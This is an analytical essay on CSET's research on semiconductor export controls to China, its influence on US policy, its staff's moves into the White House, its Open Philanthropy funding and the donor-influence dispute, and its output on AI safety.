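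Khan wanted companies to keep selling finished chips to China for peaceful commercial purposes, and governments to deny them only to the Chinese state, supercomputing centres, human-rights violators and companies that worked with the military. Private Chinese buyers were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, while Beijing gave its own industry about $15 billion in subsidies. Continued sales would therefore help pay for the American lead and keep China dependent, which would let democracies cut off dangerous users. For AI chips, he proposed that sellers first report who was buying them. He also wanted cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to check the identity of large customers, since a Chinese company could use an American shell company to rent chips it was not allowed to buy.

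Allies had to take part because the United States did not make the advanced lithography machines. Acting alone could also cause U.S. companies to lose sales to foreign competitors, as earlier U.S. restrictions on satellite exports had. The existing international body for export controls had 42 members, including Russia, so Khan proposed a smaller group of chip-producing countries.

Domestically, he recommended public funding for research and leading-edge chip factories. The U.S. share of world chip manufacturing capacity had fallen by two-thirds since 1990, to 10 percent. He also recommended removing tariffs on American chips packaged in China and, drawing on CSET's immigration research, admitting more foreign engineers. He thought the United States should offer to relax the strictest export controls if China ended its subsidies.

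### Objections and replies

Khan expected American, Japanese and Dutch equipment makers to earn $12.5 billion from fabs in China in 2021. Assuming a gross margin of 45 percent and two years of reduced sales, he calculated that a complete ban would cost them $11.2 billion. A cut-off at 28 nanometres would reduce this to $6.3 billion, and one at 16 nanometres to $920 million. Governments could make up the loss with research grants. He assumed that the loss would last only two years because the world would still need the same number of chips, so new factories elsewhere would buy the machines that China could not. But he conceded that Chinese subsidies had encouraged extra purchases, which other buyers would not replace.

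Another objection was that controls would push China to become self-sufficient. There was a precedent, since Chinese supercomputing centres had switched to Chinese-designed chips when Washington stopped them from buying Intel's. Khan replied that governments should restrict only what China could not make, and preferably several kinds of machine at once, so that China would have to replace them all. Controls would also keep foreign technicians from passing on their skills. He expected China to need at least a decade to develop commercial EUV machines, though he allowed that a surprise was possible.

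Khan was less worried about machines being smuggled. They fill rooms and break easily, and the manufacturer usually helps install them. He knew of no case in which a buyer in China had diverted one. He wanted the identity checks because evasion through cloud computing was easier.

Controls could also make the rivalry worse. China supplied 80 percent of US imports of rare earths, a group of metals used in chip-making, and might retaliate by cutting off the supply or punishing foreign companies. Khan thought drastic retaliation unlikely because it would drive business out of China, and he advised governments to avoid controls with purely economic aims. This is his weakest reply, because however narrowly governments wrote the rules, their declared purpose would be to keep China dependent on its rivals for a technology that he said underpinned all industry and military power. He shared the funder's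 concern with safety, and suggested restricting access to AI chips for anyone whose unsafe development might start a "race to the bottom".

### Uptake in Washington

The clearest trace of the research is in the NSCAI's final report of March 2021. Van Gerven reports in *US report recommends sinking more ASML exports to China* that the commission urged the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to adopt "presumptive denial" of licences for equipment that could make chips at 16 nanometres and below, and singled out EUV and immersion machines. The countries, machines, legal method and one of the cut-offs match Khan's paper of two months earlier, and CSET says the commission cited its research. But Matheny sat on the commission, so this does not show that the argument had persuaded people with no connection to CSET.

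CSET also says that Congress incorporated its findings into the CHIPS for America Act, which became law as part of the defence authorisation act for 2021. Its staff had advised Congress on the bill at lawmakers' request. But the industry's association was campaigning for similar spending in 2020, so CSET's influence is hard to separate from the industry's. The law authorised grants for factories but provided no money for the grants, and Khan urged Congress to fund them. Congress did so in 2022, providing $52.7 billion for domestic chip-making. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) traced that decision to pandemic shortages, inflation and worry about relying on Taiwan.

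The White House published its supply chain review on 8 June 2021. CSIS's *Experts React* notes that four federal departments carried it out. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Biden Administration Supply Chain Reports Deeper Dive 3* (2021), the review recommended export controls on chip-making equipment and technology to protect the American lead. CSET had answered the Commerce Department's request for information on chip supply chains, but that does not show that the review took the idea of equipment controls from Khan.

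### The controls of October 2022

In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed much broader controls. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors and Artificial Intelligence*, they required licences for certain advanced manufacturing equipment going to chip-makers in China and Macau, and were meant to limit China's ability to make or buy advanced chips for AI.

The equipment rules resemble Khan's main recommendation, but the policy departed from his advice in two ways. It restricted advanced AI chips for China as a whole, whereas he had wanted sales to civilian buyers to continue, and the United States acted before its allies did. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Introduction to AI chip making in China* dates Japan's equipment controls to May 2023 and the Dutch ones to June 2023.

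The government also had its own precedents. In 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch declined to renew ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to China. In 2020, Washington barred factories anywhere in the world from using American equipment to make chips for Huawei without a licence. Khan described both in his 2021 paper. CSET had lent him to the National Security Council before the 2022 rules appeared, so he may have influenced them directly, but his presence there does not show what he contributed. His papers probably helped make equipment controls a familiar and workable option, though the evidence does not show that the rules would have been different without them.

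### The forecasts and the later record

The lithography forecast has three years left to run and now looks somewhat less likely to hold. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) reported that China had begun making its own immersion machines, with about five planned for 2026 and roughly 20 for 2027. SMEE had planned to introduce such a machine by 2022. These numbers are too small for a competitive industry, but China can now make a type of machine that Khan's plan depended on withholding. China has also built an EUV prototype, which has not yet produced any chips. Khan's expectation that commercial EUV machines would take at least until 2031 still looks reasonable.

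Khan's forecast that Chinese factories would fall back to 90-nanometre chips has not been properly tested. It assumed that China would lose access to foreign equipment, but in March 2021 only EUV machines were restricted, and the Dutch did not announce wider controls for another two years. Khan had already noticed that Chinese factories were stockpiling.

China still has trouble making AI chips. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, which argues for a complete ban on sales of advanced AI chips and equipment to China, says China's output is severely constrained and its chips are at least one generation behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, lists EUV machines, TSMC and high-bandwidth memory among the main chokepoints in the supply of AI chips. Khan and colleagues largely missed the memory chokepoint. They wrote in 2021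 that memory chip design was unlikely to remain a major chokepoint for China, but the Biden administration later added high-bandwidth memory to the controls, according to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025).

The dispute over lost sales has shifted from machines to chips. When the Trump administration restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules, the company reported a loss of $5.5 billion. ITIF's *Export Controls Chip Away US AI Leadership* (2025) argued that the restriction would weaken American companies and speed up China's efforts to replace them, much as Khan had warned about broad chip controls. A year later, demand for AI chips exceeded supply. CNAS (2026), the think tank that had published Danzig's report, pointed out that every chip sold to China was one fewer for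 American and allied buyers. While the shortage lasts, Nvidia will probably find other buyers for the chips it cannot sell to China.

Chips are also much easier to smuggle than lithography machines. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a May 2025 bill that would require exporters to build location checks into chips and report any evidence of diversion. The proposal shows that lawmakers thought exporters were losing track of chips, but not how many chips reached China.

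The 2022 rules also did not stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips through cloud services inside or outside China, according to the Congressional Research Service. Khan had proposed controls on large cloud purchases in January 2021.

Even so, in late 2026 the best Chinese models were only some months behind the leading American ones. The best-documented Chinese success relied on American hardware, which is consistent with the claim that advanced AI needs advanced chips. According to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained its May 2024 model on Nvidia chips that it had stockpiled before the controls. It trained its better-known R1 model on another Nvidia chip, which the US government did not restrict until October 2023.

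CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* acknowledges that the government implemented the export controls badly but credits them with preserving an American advantage in computing power. Without them, it argues, the first cluster of a million AI chips might well have been in China. Nobody can check this claim directly, but senior executives at two Chinese AI companies have complained of a lack of advanced chips.

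## Matheny's departure, staff in government and the dispute over the funder

By the time the Biden administration restricted chip exports in October 2022, at least four people from CSET, including Matheny, had worked for the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president. FedScoop, a news site about government technology, listed Matheny's three titles: deputy assistant to the president for technology and national security, coordinator for technology and national security at the NSC, and deputy director for national security in the Office of Science and Technology Policy.

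CSET's timeline of its first three years dates Matheny's White House appointment to February 2021. The centre announced it on Twitter on 8 March, according to Nextgov's *Biden’s Latest Tech Appointments*. He served in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), so he probably accepted the job in February and started in March. The NSCAI had just published its final report, and FedScoop noted that he would help to oversee changes he had recommended as one of its commissioners. He later became chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a much larger research organisation.

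Dewey Murdick, the director of data science, took over as interim director, and CSET announced him as director in July 2021. He stayed until September 2025, when Helen Toner succeeded him as interim director (CSET, 2025).

### Staff who went into government

Tarun Chhabra, a senior fellow at CSET who had served on President Obama's NSC staff, left before Matheny did. In January 2021 CSET reported that President-elect Biden had named him the NSC's senior director for technology and national security. ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* notes that he later held Matheny's former post as coordinator, and then became head of national security policy at the AI company Anthropic.

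Ben Buchanan, who led the CyberAI project, worked in the White House from 2021 to 2025. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *A Conversation with Ben Buchanan on National Security and AI Policy*, he was the White House special advisor for AI and a director for technology and national security at the NSC.

Saif Khan, the chip researcher, held the same NSC title. CSET had lent him to the council by the time of its three-year report, and ARLIS, a research laboratory at the University of Maryland, later listed him as a visiting professor while he was serving at the council. According to IFP's *Saif Khan*, he was also counselor for critical and emerging technologies to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department administers export controls on chips. All four therefore worked in the same part of the NSC, on the subject CSET was founded to study.

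In its three-year report, CSET counted 19 former staff and students who had moved into public service, about one in nine of the 95 staff and 78 students who had worked there by then. The count includes junior as well as senior posts. Cindy Martinez, for example, came to CSET from the Department of Homeland Security as a student analyst and left to become a policy analyst at the Pentagon's AI centre.

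Both CSET and its funder intended such moves. In 2019 Open Philanthropy listed preparing staff and students for "key roles within the policy community" among the goals of its grant, and CSET described careers in policymaking as one of its two main aims.

### How universities lend staff to the government

Buchanan and Khan entered government on secondment, which let them work there while a university still employed them. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows this, and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) sets out the rules in its guide, *Intergovernment Personnel Act*. The agency and the university sign a written agreement, which OPM does not have to approve. The employee must already have worked for the university for at least 90 days. An assignment lasts up to two years, and the agency can extend it for two more. Seconded staff can lead projects and assign work but cannot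 formally appraise federal employees.

The agency may pay all, some or none of the cost. Federal conflict-of-interest law still applies, so seconded staff may not take part in matters in which they or an organisation they are connected with have a financial interest.

Matheny used this law to hire Buchanan and asked him to help with AI policy, according to documents that the Washington Examiner obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed the university every month, so taxpayers rather than CSET's donors paid for his work in the White House. It is hard to say how typical this was, because GAO, the auditing agency of Congress, found that OPM lacked complete and accurate data on how agencies used the programme.

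### The grants of 2021

Open Philanthropy warned in 2019 that it would need to reconsider its support for CSET if Matheny left. In January 2021 it recommended $8 million in general support for the centre, particularly for work on security and AI, and still named Matheny as its leader. It made a much larger grant that August, after he had left.

Open Philanthropy put its August general support for CSET at $38.92 million over three years, while CSET announced an increase of $42 million. The difference is a separate grant of $3.33 million, which Open Philanthropy made for a study of "dual-use" biology, research that could do harm as well as good. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* dates both grants to August 2021. Good Ventures is the foundation through which Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, give their money.

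| Date | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Founding grant | $55.00 million |
| January 2021 | General support | $8.00 million |
| August 2021 | General support | $38.92 million |
| August 2021 | Study of dual-use biology | $3.33 million |
| Total | | $105.25 million |

The total matches CSET's statement that it would have more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025. The Washington Examiner's figure of $97 million appears to leave out the January 2021 grant.

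Open Philanthropy decided that CSET was worth supporting without Matheny. Its August grants came a month after CSET announced Murdick's appointment, so it may have waited to see who would lead the centre. It already knew Murdick and had praised him as a member of the founding team. Murdick told The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, that the first grant had been "basically a risk" and that the new one was a validation of the centre's work.

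The new money also kept CSET dependent on one donor, Open Philanthropy. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records a $3 million grant to CyberAI in March 2022, in addition to the $2 million that launched the project, and CSET announced $500,000 from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. These grants total about a twentieth of what Open Philanthropy gave. CSET also thanked anonymous donors in its three-year report.

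### The charge of donor influence

In October 2023 Politico published Brendan Bordelon's investigation of Open Philanthropy. As Fortune (2023) summarised it, a group backed by Silicon Valley billionaires and tied to OpenAI and Anthropic was covertly gaining influence across Washington and paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that the fellows would draw lawmakers' attention to the long-term risks of AI and away from more immediate problems.

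Paying someone to work in a congressional office is a more direct form of influence than funding a think tank whose employees later find government jobs. CSET mostly fit the second description, but it also had a congressional fellowship programme. Tina Huang, who co-wrote the 2019 talent report, worked through the programme for a member of Congress with a leading role on AI. In 2021 CSET said that current members of its staff were serving as fellows in both Congress and the executive branch.

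In July 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, asked the Federal Trade Commission, the Commerce Department, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Transportation whether they had used the secondment law to bring in temporary AI staff from technology companies, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that technology executives had earlier helped to fund dozens of science jobs in the administration in this way. Cruz argued that such fellows might shape policy to benefit their organisations' funders, and he named Moskovitz. Buchanan did not work at any of the four agencies.

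In 2026 the Washington Examiner added an accusation about Moskovitz's financial interests. He had been a major investor in Anthropic's $124 million first funding round in early 2021, around the time Matheny and Buchanan joined the administration. Buchanan then helped design the restrictions on chip exports to China, which Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep. Buchanan replied that he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff. He also pointed out that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

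Khan first argued for controls on chip-making equipment in 2019, before Anthropic existed, which counts against the idea that CSET's case for export controls was meant to benefit the company. Moskovitz's later investment in Anthropic still created the appearance of a conflict of interest. In 2025 he transferred his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid that appearance.

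Murdick had already answered a more general version of the charge in his interview with Schneider, which seems to date from late 2021. He said CSET took no money from governments or companies and had a "firewall" between its funders' priorities and its research. He also said Open Philanthropy had no editorial control and did not review whom the centre hired. Schneider was not fully persuaded, because he thought the relationship was different when there was only one funder.

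Schneider also saw an advantage in having a single donor, because a think tank that needs many donations of $100,000 to $500,000 will struggle to pay for anything unusual. His example was CSET's Map of Science, an online tool that sorts about 240 million research articles into clusters so that users can see which fields are growing fastest. Khan's chip research had also needed a patient donor.

A firewall can stop a donor from changing a report or blocking an appointment, but the donor has already chosen which people to fund. Open Philanthropy had backed Matheny partly for his outlook, and Toner had worked there. The Washington Examiner made a similar point, accepting that the ties did not prove that donors had dictated anyone's views, because donors often support people who already agree with them. This still gives wealthy donors' preferences more weight in policy debates. The public evidence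 supports the milder charge that Open Philanthropy's money helped people whose outlook it liked become prominent enough for senior government jobs, but does not show that it told them what to do in those jobs.

### How much CSET published on AI safety

An opposite concern is that CSET may have spent most of the grant studying competition with China, although Open Philanthropy had justified the grant largely by citing the danger of accidents and arms races.

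CSET's *Publications* lists nine items from around September and October 2020. Two concerned investment in AI companies, and one each concerned the demand for AI workers, the chip industry's workforce, Chinese research combining AI with brain science, American research policy and cooperation with allies. The other two were a translated speech by Xi Jinping and a set of recommendations for the next US administration. None was mainly about AI safety. Nine items are too few to represent two years of work, but the three-year report gives a similar impression. The six subjects it features are foreign talent, the American AI workforce, chips, cybersecurity, the Map of Science and China.

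CSET did publish some work on safety under Matheny. In December 2019 Andrew Imbrie and Elsa Kania wrote *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers*, a policy brief on how rival countries might cooperate to reduce the dangers of military AI. It is the publication closest to Danzig's proposal that the United States help its opponents keep control of their own systems. Another CSET brief, on Chinese experts' views of military AI, found that the experts were worried about strategic stability and unintended escalation. The CyberAI team studied how attackers could manipulate AI systems.

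*Key Concepts in AI Safety*, by Tim Rudner and Toner, came out in March 2021, just as Matheny was starting at the White House. It introduced policymakers to three kinds of problem in machine learning. Robustness is a system's ability to keep working safely in conditions it did not meet in training. Assurance means that people can understand and monitor the system's behavior. Specification means giving a system a goal that matches what its engineers want. Toner and Zachary Arnold published *AI Accidents* later that year, and CSET's plans for 2022 included research on when AI systems fail and how to test them. The work closest to the funder's stated concern therefore grew mainly after Matheny left.

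Research on China could still serve that concern. A government that overestimates its rival may rush to deploy systems before they are safe, and CSET's spending study gave officials a reason to doubt the most alarming figure. Mark Lewis, a former director of defence research and engineering at the Pentagon, said people often cited CSET's work in department meetings, and he summed up its message as "China is not 10 feet tall." CSET chose to publish his praise, but Lewis was specific about who used the research and for what.

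The chip papers are harder to reconcile with the funder's worry about arms races. They recommended keeping a rival behind, which might give the leading countries more time to be careful or make the race more bitter. When Schneider asked how fears about humanity's future affected the centre's daily work, Murdick replied that correcting myths and giving busy officials clear options in the short term would help avoid the long-term risks. That is a reasonable case for the strategy, but it would justify almost any good research on AI policy, so it cannot show that CSET struck the right balance between competition and safety.
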